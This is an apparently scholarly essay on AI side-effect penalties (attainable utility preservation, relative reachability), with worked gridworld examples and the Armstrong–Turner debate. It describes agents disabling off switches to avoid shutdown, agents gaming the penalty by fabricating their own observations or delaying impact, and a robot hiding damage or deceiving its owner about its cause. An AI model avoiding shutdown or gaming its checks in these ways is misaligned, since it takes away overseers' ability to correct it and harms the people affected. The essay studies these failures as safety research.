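If the robot does nothing, its best plan for the intact-vase goal is to stay in room A and collect 0.9 at every step, which is worth $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9.0$. If it breaks the vase, its best plan is to collect 0.4 once and then stay in room B for 0.7 per step, which is worth $0.4 + 0.9 \times 7.0 = 6.7$. These values start one step in the future, so their difference is discounted once and the penalty is $0.9 \times (9.0 - 6.7) = 2.07$.

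Breaking the vase helps with the broken-vase goal, but the penalty is still 0.63. The gain is small because the robot could otherwise break the vase one step later. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty for breaking the vase is at most 0.9 if doing so helps with a goal, but can reach 9 if it hinders one. The average penalty over both goals is 1.35 for breaking the vase and 0.64 for walking to room B. A single random goal can be misleading, since with the broken-vase goal alone, walking to room B has a slightly higher penalty than breaking the vase.

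The size of these numbers depends on arbitrary units, since a designer who multiplies every auxiliary reward by 100 also multiplies the penalty by 100. Turner and colleagues therefore use a scaled form in the 2019 paper. They divide the summed differences by the total attainable utility after doing nothing:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

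In the example, the scaled penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is about 0.16 for breaking the vase and 0.08 for walking to room B. They suggest reading $\lambda$ loosely as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be misspecified.

Relative reachability (RR) is a special case of AUP that uses one auxiliary goal per state, rewarded only in that state, and penalises only reductions in the agent's ability to pursue those goals.

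### Easily reversed actions cost little

Walking to room B is cheap because the robot can walk back. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this in the 2020 paper. Suppose the agent can get from state $s$ to state $s'$ in $k_1$ steps and back again in $k_2$ steps, with certainty in both directions. For every goal with rewards between 0 and 1,

$$\big|V_R^*(s) - V_R^*(s')\big| \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma^{\max(k_1,k_2)}}{1-\gamma}$$

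To see why, suppose $s'$ has the higher value. An agent in $s$ can travel to $s'$ first. In the worst case it earns nothing for $k_1$ steps and then does as well as if it had started in $s'$, so $V_R^*(s) \ge \gamma^{k_1} V_R^*(s')$. The bound follows because no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. The argument for the other direction is the same.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, which makes the agent short-sighted, an action that takes one step to undo can change attainable utility by at most 1, out of a possible 10. An action that takes 20 steps to undo can change it by up to 8.8, almost as much as an irreversible one. With $\gamma = 0.996$, which Turner and colleagues used in most of the gridworld experiments, an action that takes 20 steps to undo can change attainable utility by at most about 19, out of a possible 250.

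The bound holds for every goal of this kind, including the correct one that nobody has written down. If the agent can always return to its starting state quickly, the designers know they have lost little, whatever they turn out to want. But many tasks make a return impossible, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. The bound is also only an upper limit on the loss, so it doesn't guarantee that irreversible actions cause a large one.

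### Why gains count as impact

AUP penalises gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses. Getting better at pursuing the correct goal does no harm in itself, but Turner and colleagues point out that the designers must also remain able to correct the agent. An agent penalised only for losses can avoid shutdown without penalty, as the loss-only versions of RR did when they disabled the off switch. If gains count too, hiding in the factory to avoid shutdown is one of the most heavily penalised things the agent can do, because it raises attainable utility for nearly every goal. Shutting itself down without being asked also incurs a large penalty, because that would destroy attainable utility, so the agent has a reason to accept whatever was going to happen.

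A comparison over a single step can miss most of this. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent has two steps to disable its off switch, and one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, its attainable utility is $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it does nothing, it can still disable the switch at the second step, so its attainable utility is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is only 1, whereas with $\gamma = 0.996$ the difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. They solve this with inaction rollouts, as Krakovna and colleagues did for RR. If the agent does nothing throughout the rollout, it ends up switched off, so the penalty for disabling the switch is large.

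### The 2018 version and its claims

The original AUP was more ambitious than the later formulas. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner defines goals over action-observation histories (records of everything the agent has done and observed) rather than over states of the world. A utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and a deactivated agent scores 0. The attainable utility of an action is the highest score the agent can expect over a fixed number of future steps if it takes that action first. In the ideal, uncomputable version, the auxiliary set contains every computable utility function.

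Turner proves that there is "no free attainable utility": if an action changes how well the agent can pursue its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes how well the agent can pursue at least one other goal. In the ideal version, an agent therefore can't do anything useful for its task without being penalised.

This theorem doesn't show that the penalty will be large, or that it will track anything people care about, because a copy of the agent's own utility function with every score halved counts as another goal. Any change in the original shows up in the copy at half the size. Turner acknowledges that the result isn't enough to show that AUP meaningfully penalises every high-impact action, and he relies on the power argument for that.

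Every useful action incurs some penalty, so the agent needs a budget. Turner measures impact in units of a tiny reference action, such as signalling a device to make one paperclip, and allows the agent a fixed number of these units. The designer starts with a very small budget and raises it until the agent becomes useful. In principle, the designer does not need to know which side effects are possible.

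The essay lists properties that an impact measure should have and ticks them off for AUP, with a tick meaning anything from "probably true" to "provably true". One property is that the measure is value-agnostic. Turner argues that if an action is impactful regardless of human values, the reason must be fairly simple, so it will apply to many other goals, which the action will also affect. Critics reply that this objectivity has drawbacks.

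AUP also gets a tick for being representation-agnostic, meaning that it works whatever concepts the agent uses to describe the world. Turner objects that RR needs a sensible way of dividing the world into states and a good measure of distance between them, and that both may be hard philosophical problems with no simple solution. RR therefore depends on an ontology, a list of what exists and which differences count, whereas AUP over histories needs only the agent's actions and observations.

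Turner's experiments in that essay did not test this claim. He used small gridworlds, and each auxiliary goal was to reach one particular state of the board. He notes that with such goals AUP is essentially a generalisation of RR. The 2019 and 2020 papers also define auxiliary goals as reward functions over states, so they have the same dependence on a state representation that he had criticised in RR.

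He also conceded that less capable, near-term agents will need auxiliary goals that relate directly to whatever they should be careful about. Advanced agents might manage with random goals, because they would understand how resources and abilities connect one goal with another. For a robot crossing a factory floor, he suggested goals moderately related to cleaning and stacking pallets, and conjectured that the robot would then move fairly carefully. The designer would not have to list side effects or judge whether they are good or bad. However, someone would still have to know that the floor and the pallets matter, and it is hard to know this about features nobody has thought of.

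Turner also describes several ways an agent could cheat. For example, it could build a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and shows the agent observations that keep its attainable utility constant, while it pursues its real goal without limit. It could also delay an impact until after the period that the penalty covers. He proposes to penalise every action that does not bring the agent closer to its own goal than doing nothing would, since building such a device is a detour. He expected this to work but had no proof.

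### The gridworld experiments

Only a few months later, Turner reported in *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* that random goals were enough to produce low-impact behaviour in gridworlds. The 2019 paper gives the details. Turner and colleagues used five small environments:

- In Options, the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner for good.
- In Damage, a person paces back and forth across the agent's route, and the agent should not bump into them.
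- In Correction, an off switch ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. The agent should leave it alone, even though it then never reaches the goal.
- In Offset, the agent should save the vase from the conveyor belt and not put it back.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not stop it.

By default, Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary goals for each trial, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. A model-free agent, which learns from experience without predicting what its actions will do, learned the Q-values of all these goals over 6,000 episodes, exploring at random in the first 4,000. The other AUP agents used the same learned values but had a perfect model of the environment and planned nine steps ahead. The researchers then changed one design choice at a time.

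| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| RR, inaction baseline, losses only | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, gains and losses | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP, model-free | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
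| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |

The starting-state baseline fails by causing interference and the inaction baseline fails by causing offsetting, as they did for RR. The model-free agent fails Correction because it compares only one step ahead, and the agents that count only losses fail it because they incur no penalty for disabling the switch.

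Turner and colleagues do not credit the random goals for AUP's better results than RR in the table. They expected RR to pass all five tests as well if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. AUP's practical advantage is that it needs far less computation. RR compares every pair of states, while AUP learns only one set of Q-values per auxiliary goal, and five random goals were enough.

Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that attainable utilities are correlated across goals. If they weren't, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". This seems right, but the way they drew the goals explains much of the result. Every state had its own random reward, so every goal depended on the position of the crate. Similarly, in the two-room example, breaking the vase removes two of the four states, and a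 random goal has a 50% chance of having its highest reward in one of those two. The chance that none of five random goals does is 1 in 32. A few goals are enough because the state representation already includes the vase. The experiments therefore don't contradict Turner's concession about near-term agents, since each random goal was directly related to everything in the grid.

The results also depended on $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. With a low $\gamma$, the agent incurred a substantial penalty just for moving, as the bound on reversible actions suggests. In Options, side effects returned when $\lambda$ was small. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never reached the goal in any environment. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces the attainable utility of every auxiliary goal to zero, so the scaled penalty is exactly $\lambda$ and the agent's net reward for finishing is $1 - \lambda$. A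 designer can start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful, much as with the 2018 impact budget.

For environments that the agent observes only partly, Turner and colleagues propose, but did not test, a compromise between random goals and a list of side effects. A designer could train the agent to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets, and keep the Q-values from each task. Later, on a more ambitious task, the agent would be penalised for anything that affected its ability to do the earlier ones. This might protect many features that nobody listed, if they were relevant to one of those earlier tasks.

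### When the true goal arrives later

The experiments show that AUP often behaves well, but not what problem it solves. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) tries to define that problem as a game between a person and an assistant. The person knows the true reward function, while the assistant knows only a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over possible ones. The assistant has to decide how to act until some random time, when the person reveals the true reward function and the assistant starts optimising it.

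A taxi driver between passengers is in this position. The driver doesn't know the next destination yet, so it makes sense to wait somewhere with quick access to many likely customers. Turner and colleagues prove that the assistant should similarly balance the reward it expects to collect before the revelation against its ability to optimise a range of goals afterwards. They measure this ability by a quantity called POWER:

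$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\big]$$

This is the average optimal value over all possible goals, excluding the current state's reward and rescaled so that it doesn't grow with the time horizon. In the two-room example, let $\mathcal{D}$ give every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, POWER in room A is about 0.79 while the vase is intact and 0.67 once it is broken. These values are close to the average maximum of four random rewards (0.8) and of two (0.67), because the robot can choose among four states before the vase breaks and two afterwards.

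The solution is particularly simple if the person has the same probability $p$ of revealing the goal at every step. The assistant can then act as in an ordinary MDP with the reward

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,\bar{V}(s)$$

and the discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $\bar{R}(s)$ is the average reward for state $s$ over all the possible goals, and $\bar{V}(s)$ is its average optimal value. The future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues is approximately a special case, with reaching a state as the only kind of goal.

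This gives a good justification for keeping options open, but it doesn't lead to AUP. In the formula above, a gain in attainable utility always counts in the assistant's favour, whereas AUP penalises gains. Turner and colleagues also derive a version with an inaction baseline, which looks more like AUP. However, the assistant can't influence what would have happened under inaction, so subtracting the baseline doesn't change its choices. They warn that an agent which maximises its own POWER might prevent people from correcting it. This can't happen in their game, because the assistant's actions don't affect when the correction happens. The model therefore leaves out the main reason for penalising gains. They say that they have not derived AUP or any other existing method as a solution, and that choosing a baseline and whether to count gains "remains more of an art than a science".

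Turner and colleagues also tested AUP against this standard in Options and Damage. After each agent had acted for 10 steps, they revealed a true goal and credited the agent with the best score it could still achieve. Over 1,000 random true goals, the AUP agent beat an agent without a penalty on 78% in Options, with an average advantage of 15.6 points. In Damage, it did better on only 49%, with an average advantage of 1.2 points. With $\gamma = 0.996$, the best possible score for such a goal is about 250, so even the advantage in Options is modest. They did not know why the results differed between the two environments.

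When the true goal was the one the designers intended, which rewards reaching the target and penalises the side effect, the AUP agent was ahead by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. When the goal was reversed to reward the side effect and penalise reaching the target, the agent was behind by only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage. The loss was small because the agent had not yet pushed the crate or bumped into the person and could still do so once the goal required it.

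## The objection that a penalty sees only what its representation separates

According to the objection, every impact measure can respond only to differences that its state representation keeps. In the AUP gridworlds, the state of the board included the crate and the off switch, so every auxiliary goal depended on them. But the two-room robot's four represented states leave out the pot plant, so no goal defined on those states can depend on it. The 2020 survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues classifies relative reachability (RR) as a method for handling observable side effects.

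### A derivation of the limit

The limit can be derived from the definition of AUP. Let $\varphi(s)$ be the representation of world state $s$, and suppose that each auxiliary goal gives a reward $r_i(\varphi(s))$, so that it depends on the world only through the representation. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$, it will visit each represented state $z$ with a certain discounted frequency:

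$$\mu_\pi(z) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \Pr\big(\varphi(s_t) = z \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi\big)$$

Every visit to $z$ earns $r_i(z)$, so the expected discounted reward is the sum of $r_i(z)\,\mu_\pi(z)$ over all $z$. Let $M(s,a)$ be the set of all frequency lists that some policy can attain after action $a$. Then

$$Q_i^*(s,a) = \max_{\mu \in M(s,a)} \sum_z r_i(z)\, \mu(z)$$

The state of the world enters this formula only through $M(s,a)$. If an action leaves the same attainable set as a no-op would, so that $M(s,a) = M(s,\varnothing)$, both Q-values are equal for every goal. The penalty is then zero, however many goals the designer draws and however large $\lambda$ is. RR has the same limit, because no represented state becomes harder to reach if the agent can still produce the same sequences of represented states with the same probabilities.

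Conversely, if an action changes the attainable set, it changes the attainable utility of at least one auxiliary goal. The attainable set is convex because the agent can toss a coin to choose between two policies, and it is closed when there are finitely many states and actions. A closed convex set is determined by its maxima over all linear functions, and each auxiliary goal is one such function. In two dimensions, this means you can reconstruct a shape without dents by sliding a ruler up to it from every direction and noting where it touches. The action also changes the attainable utility of goals with very similar rewards, so a designer who keeps drawing goals with an independent random reward for every represented state will eventually draw one whose attainable utility changes.

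"Eventually" may take more goals than is practical, and a narrow encoder adds to the problem. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues defined the auxiliary goals as weighted sums of an encoder's latent features, with random weights between 0 and 1, or as the encoder's output when there was only one feature. These goals always reward higher feature values. If an action stops the agent from lowering a latent feature but leaves all its ways of raising it, none of these goals will detect the loss, however many the designer draws. With a single latent feature, the attainable discounted totals form an interval, and the penalty depends only on its upper end.

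Replacing the Q-values with other scoring functions doesn't remove the limit. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* allows arbitrary scoring functions, but two actions that give every function the same input still get the same scores.

### A dead plant and a blown fuse

With undiscounted reachability over the 8 states of the world, killing the pot plant puts the 4 states with a living plant out of reach, so the RR penalty is $4/8 = 0.5$, the same as for breaking the vase. Over the 4 represented states, the penalty for killing the plant is 0.

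We can replace the plant with a hidden fuse in room A. If the robot blows the fuse, the door between the rooms locks permanently, leaving the robot in room A. No sensor reports on the fuse, just as none reported on the plant, and the robot's next observation is the same as if it had done nothing. But the robot can no longer reach the two represented states in room B, so the RR penalty over the four represented states is $2/4 = 0.5$. Blowing the fuse incurs a penalty because the fuse controls access to states that the representation includes.

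AUP can also penalize blowing the fuse, but only with some goals. The two random goals in the earlier AUP example give no penalty for it, because the best plan for each stays in room A. A goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step in room B, and nothing elsewhere, is worth 9 before the robot blows the fuse and 0 afterwards, so the penalty is 8.1 after one step of discounting. If the designer gives each represented state a random reward between 0 and 1, slightly under half of all goals have a best plan that leads to room B. With five random goals, the chance that none gives a penalty for the lock is therefore about 1 in 28.

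### When learned values register the lock

These penalties assume that the robot computes its values from an accurate model that includes the fuse. A robot that learns its values from experience may get a penalty of zero for blowing the fuse even with the right goals.

In the 2019 gridworlds, Turner and colleagues had the agent learn its auxiliary Q-values with a one-step update:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big[R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\Big]$$

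The agent moves its old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target, which consists of the reward it just received and its current estimate of what the next state is worth. This is called bootstrapping, because the agent learns one estimate from another. Bootstrapping worked in the gridworlds, where the agent could distinguish every state. But suppose the two-room robot stores its estimates by represented state. Whether it blows the fuse or does nothing, it gets the same reward and its next represented state is "room A, vase intact". Both actions have the same target, so their estimates converge to the same value and the penalty is zero.

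For example, take the goal that rewards time in room B, and suppose that the door was locked in half of the robot's recorded attempts to walk there. Its estimate $V$ for room A then settles where

$$V = 0.9\,(0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times V)$$

which gives about 8.18. The robot values both blowing the fuse and doing nothing at $0.9 \times 8.18 \approx 7.4$, although the correct values are 0 and 8.1. The locked door has made room A as a whole seem a little less valuable, and none of the loss counts against the action that caused it.

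Inaction rollouts don't solve this, because a robot standing still in room A observes the same thing whether or not the door is locked.

Multi-step returns recover some of the difference. The agent adds up the rewards it received over $n$ steps, then uses an estimate for the rewards after that. The table shows the resulting targets if the robot heads for room B right after the first action and keeps trying the door, with the estimates for the two rooms fixed at 8.18 and 10.

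| Steps before using an estimate | Target after doing nothing | Target after blowing the fuse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| No estimate | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |

This works only if the robot tries the door. If it spends the next 20 steps sweeping room A, the rewards are the same with and without the fuse. An agent busy with its main task may rarely do what an auxiliary goal would require, so its experience may contain few examples that reveal the lock.

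### What a representation can drop without harming the task

The difference between the plant and the fuse corresponds to a distinction in the theory of state abstraction, which deals with when an agent can merge several states into one and still act well. The standard classification comes from Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. In a later paper, Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise its five types, which run from strict to permissive:

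| What the merged states must share | Does planning stay optimal? | Does Q-learning lead to an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | yes | yes |
| Q-values under every policy | yes | yes |
| Optimal Q-values | yes | yes |
| The best action and its value | yes | yes, though the values may not converge |
| The best action only | not always | not always |

The strictest type is also called bisimulation. It merges two states only if every action has the same reward in both and the same chance of leading to each merged state (*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, 2022). *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) notes that such abstractions preserve the Markov property of the original states.

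With the fuse, the robot's four-state representation isn't a bisimulation, because it merges a world where walking to room B works with one where it doesn't. The merged worlds also have different optimal Q-values for a goal that needs room B, so the guarantee for Q-learning doesn't apply, and one-step bootstrapping gives wrong values. But a designer could look for this kind of failure in the data, because the same action in the same represented state sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, depending on what the robot did earlier.

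The plant leaves no such traces. Worlds where it is alive and worlds where it is dead have identical rewards and transitions between represented states, so merging them is a perfect bisimulation. An agent can leave the plant out of its representation without any loss to its task or to any goal defined on that representation. This is a sensible standard for doing a task efficiently, but a side effect is by definition a change the task did not require, so an encoder trained to keep only what the task requires will tend to discard the features that a side-effect penalty should protect.

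An example from Walsh and colleagues shows how this happens. In their small grid world, a state consists of horizontal and vertical positions, a colour and a counter. One action advances the colour, with a negative reward that depends on the current colour, and another advances the counter, with a fixed negative reward. An abstraction that preserves optimal Q-values keeps both positions and the colour. One that preserves the best action and its value drops the colour, since the agent never needs to change it, and one that preserves just the best action keeps only the horizontal position. All three drop the counter, because no reward depends on it. If the counter were the setting on someone's medical device, an agent using any of these abstractions could not compute a penalty for changing it.

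Walsh and colleagues propose a more cautious algorithm. It solves several source tasks, finds the relevant features for each, and keeps every feature that mattered in at least one. A designer could build a broader representation for an impact measure in the same way, although Walsh and colleagues note that the selected features may not be sufficient if there are few source tasks or the new task is unusual. If the designer defines random auxiliary goals on the representation itself, they can't replace the source tasks, because none of the goals will depend on a feature that the encoder has already dropped.

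In practice, encoders are likely to drop more than the exact theory allows. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) study approximate abstraction in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* because exact abstraction is of little use where no two situations are exactly alike. But whether two situations are nearly alike depends on the standard of comparison. If the standard is value to a robot that carries plates, a room with a scratched table is almost the same as a room with an unscratched one.

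### Goals defined on histories

The original AUP in *Towards a New Impact Measure* avoids part of this problem because its goals score whole histories of actions and observations directly, without an encoder. Turner called this version representation-agnostic.

This handles discarded features such as the rug, since some utility functions will depend on the pixels that show it. It also handles the fuse if the agent's model is good enough. The history records that the robot blew the fuse, so the agent can predict that the door will no longer open, even though its latest observation is unchanged.

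The penalty still does not cover the plant. The derivation also applies to histories if $\varphi$ stands for the whole sequence of observations, so an action that leaves the agent able to bring about exactly the same future observations as before receives no penalty for any utility function. Turner's proof that there is no free attainable utility rests on a similar point. The agent always has full control over its own actions, so one action can give it a better chance of a high score than another only by making favourable observations more likely. The theorem therefore applies only to changes in what the agent can expect to observe, which excludes changes that never reach its sensors.

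Even covering the features that an encoder discards is hard in practice. Turner and colleagues used an encoder in SafeLife because learning Q-values for random goals over full observations would have needed an enormous amount of experience.

### Do important changes eventually reach the agent?

A defender of generic measures can reply that very few important features stay hidden forever, because things in a house or factory depend on each other and people react to damage. A feature that nobody represented may still affect doors, floors, power supplies or what the owner does next, as the fuse does. If the agent's options depend on a feature in this way, a generic penalty will cover it without anyone having to list or sense it.

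The kitchen robot that nudges a burner tap open has no gas detector, but a gas explosion would still leave it unable to do most of what it could do before. An agent that predicts the explosion will therefore compute a large penalty before it touches the tap. To predict it, the agent needs a model that connects the tap with a leak and the leak with an explosion. The explosion must also come soon. With $\gamma = 0.996$ and one step per second, an explosion after a minute can lower attainable utility by up to 196 out of a possible 250, while an equally destructive explosion after an hour can lower it by only about 0.0001. The penalty practically vanishes because the discount factor suits a task that takes a few minutes.

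The plant's death might also affect the robot's options through the plant's owner. If she finds the plant dead and bans the robot from the room, the robot can reach fewer states, so a robot that predicts her reaction will compute a penalty. But this penalty is for the ban, so the robot can avoid it just as well by killing the plant without her noticing, or by making her blame the heating, as by leaving the plant alone.

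Other harms are severe but don't affect the agent's options at all. A robot that fills a bedroom with carbon monoxide can still go everywhere it could go before. Naiff and Goel describe reachability and attainable-utility measures as indexical, meaning that they compare worlds by what the agent can achieve in them. These measures count harm to people only if it changes what the agent can do, for example because those people would have opened doors for it.

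The reply therefore seems right about features that both people and the agent depend on, if the effects are predictable and arrive within the agent's horizon. It is much weaker for things that people need and the agent doesn't, such as breathable air, and for things with only sentimental value. The size of each group depends on the agent. If a robot works closely with people and needs their cooperation, its options depend on many more features than those of a robot working alone at night.

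A learned penalty has an advantage here. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that an agent that receives feedback may only need to observe the conditions that trigger a side effect. If the owner tells the robot not to spray cleaning fluid on the windowsill, the robot can learn a penalty for spraying there without sensing the plant. A generic measure can't do this, because it computes the penalty from the predicted consequences.

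### How fine the features should be

Designers can't solve the problem by putting as much detail as possible into the representation, because irrelevant details also change the penalties. Suppose that the two-room robot also represents whether the dust on the floor is undisturbed, and that walking to another room disturbs it permanently. The representation now has 8 states. Walking to room B makes 2 previously reachable states unreachable, so the undiscounted RR penalty for walking rises from 0 to 0.25. Breaking the vase from where the robot stands makes 3 unreachable, so the penalty for breaking it falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The penalty for walking, which is harmless, is now two-thirds of the penalty for breaking the vase.

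Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider this the fundamental challenge for any impact measure. Everything an AI does, or fails to do, rearranges particles, and the differences compound over time. Shifting the atoms that make up the US president slightly to the left hardly matters, but eliminating all humans matters a great deal. They propose to describe the world by a very large number of well-chosen variables and to treat worlds as equivalent, and so in the same cell, if all the variables have the same values. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.

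The variables should be as broad and diverse as possible, so that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. Armstrong and Levinstein think that millions or even billions may be necessary for a superintelligent AI. No variable should depend too directly on whether the AI is switched on. The AI's own electricity consumption is therefore unsuitable, but the consumption of a wider region would be suitable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

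If $X$ means that the AI is switched on and $V_w$ is the list of variable values in world $w$, one version of their penalty is

$$R = \max_w \big|\,P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\,\big|$$

The AI uses its own best estimates of the variables, so nobody has to measure them. This is an advantage over an encoder, because a variable can be included even if the AI has no sensor for it, as long as the AI can predict how its actions would affect it. A kitchen robot that had nudged the gas tap could estimate the gas concentration in the room. However, someone would have to think of including gas concentration, or another variable that changes with it. Armstrong and Levinstein's variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, are meant to catch an AI before it makes sweeping changes to the world, so they won't reveal a small side effect like a dead pot plant.

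Taken literally, the formula also becomes less sensitive as the description gets finer. Suppose 100 of the variables are as unpredictable as independent coin flips, whether or not the AI is on. No cell has a probability above $2^{-100}$, so $R$ stays below $10^{-30}$ even if the AI is certain to change every other variable. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the measure could also work. Naiff and Goel's formulation avoids this problem by taking the expected size of the largest shift in any single feature.

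Features can also be too coarse. In the example from Krakovna and colleagues where an agent swaps the sushi on the belt for a vase, RR registers the loss only if the representation distinguishes the two. A representation that records only that there is an object on the belt is the same before and after the swap.

Naiff and Goel argue that a rule based on physics, such as tracking large objects and ignoring small ones, would not supply the right level of detail. In their thought experiment, an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that a designer has to specify what is relevant to humans in order to measure impact at all. This is a serious concession for a value-agnostic measure, although choosing which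 features to represent may still be much easier than working out how much people care about each one.

Lindner and colleagues agree that overly fine features lead an agent to base its decisions on irrelevant details, but they see two problems with coarser ones. First, the world stays just as sensitive to small disturbances, and some of the results, such as a change in the weather, are visible in coarse features too. Second, an advanced AI system might benefit from changing its own features to better predict the consequences of its actions, and its designers would then no longer control how fine they are.

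## The objection that without values a measure cannot tell harm from harmless change

Even if the representation kept every variable that matters to anyone, so that a generic measure could register every relevant change, the measure would have no information about which changes are bad. Relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP) use only the environment's dynamics and a set of arbitrary goals. Suppose two homes have the same states and dynamics, but their owners want different things. An agent with the same task in both gets the same penalties and behaves identically. If an action is harmless in one home but causes a serious loss in the other, the agent will act wrongly in at least one of them.

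### A bucket of water

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) illustrates this objection with a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the edge, with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool. On the fastest route, the robot kicks the bucket into the pool. If people only want roughly that amount of water in the bucket, the robot can undo this by dipping the bucket back in. If they want the exact balance of salts, restoring it takes a lot of work, and if they want those particular molecules, recovering them is impossible. The bucket might hold ordinary water, a mixture balanced for an industrial process, or water from the last bath that the owner's husband took before he died.

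Armstrong argues that always walking around the bucket is a policy that doesn't generalise. Almost every action does irreparable harm by the standards of some goal, so an agent that avoided all such actions would do nothing. The robot has to be able to kick the bucket when nobody cares about the water and there is something to gain. Both conditions are human value judgements, so he concludes that any measure of low impact needs some information about human preferences.

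Michael Cohen, commenting on the post, replied that AUP might be partly able to tell harm from harmless change without values. Most goals that involve the water don't depend on which molecules are in the bucket, so kicking it over lowers their attainable utility by roughly the amount lost in replacing the contents. For example, suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 for every second the bucket holds a suitable mixture, with $\gamma = 0.996$ and one step per second. If the robot can replace the mixture in a minute, kicking the bucket lowers its attainable utility by about 53 out of a possible 250. If replacing it takes ten minutes, the loss is about 227. AUP therefore protects the industrial mixture, which is harder to replace, more than ordinary water. Cohen was very unsure whether AUP works this intuitively.

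A value-agnostic measure gives the bathwater no more protection than ordinary water, because the bathwater is just as easy to replace for every goal except its owner's. Losing it would also affect goals that depend on individual molecules, but losing ordinary water, or nearly anything else the robot touches, would affect those goals just as much.

Another commenter, Donald Hobson, suggested judging a difference by its later consequences. In his example, the water will later go into a nuclear reactor that explodes if the salt content is slightly off. A measure that covers consequences far enough ahead would penalize changes to this bucket but not to one that someone is about to empty into the pool anyway. Armstrong replied that people still differ in what they accept as the same. Purple-tinted alcohol is a fine replacement if any liquid will do, but nothing can replace the bathwater. Hobson's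 suggestion seems right about the reactor, because an explosion would destroy a great many options, but losing the bathwater may have no consequences beyond its owner's grief.

The off-switch gridworld has the same ambiguity. A commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* pointed out that the switch could be a signal from a supervisor, which the agent should leave alone, or an obstacle, which it should disable. An agent penalized for gaining options leaves the switch alone in both cases. It would need to know what the switch is for to behave correctly in both, and the gridworld doesn't provide that information.

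### Protecting power instead of objects

Turner thought Armstrong had framed the problem wrongly. He agreed that it is very hard to infer from the world what it would mean to affect people as little as possible, but said AUP was never meant to do this. A reasonably farsighted AUP agent would walk around the bucket, because kicking it changes the attainable utility of most goals and leaving it alone carries no real risk. He argued that what matters is that the agent doesn't take power away from people, "so we can still get it to do what we want".

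Armstrong agreed that avoiding this bucket carries little risk, but objected that in other situations the agent has to kick the equivalent of one. He also objected that random goals might or might not depend on the salt or the molecules. The robot's decision would then depend on which goals the designer happened to draw, even though the value of the water depends on people.

Krakovna thought the discussion of reversibility and molecules was a distraction. If the designer uses human preferences to choose the auxiliary goals, AUP can distinguish a precious bucket from a worthless one, and Turner and Armstrong have nothing to disagree about. If the designer doesn't, the representation may not separate cases that people would, and both buckets can get the same penalty. Armstrong called this an excellent summary. Turner also found it cogent, but said there was a deeper disagreement about what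 an impact measure needs to achieve.

In a later note on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner argues that unless an agent has an "evil" utility function, it seems to have a reason to hurt people only when doing so makes it more able to achieve its own goals. A penalty on gaining power would remove that reason without the designer needing to know anything about human values. This is a good answer to the worry that an AI might take over. It is a much weaker answer for a household robot whose learned penalty has gaps, because a robot that kicks a bucket in its path to save a few steps gains hardly any power. Turner's argument doesn't cover such losses, although they are the ones a fallback for unlisted features would mostly have to prevent.

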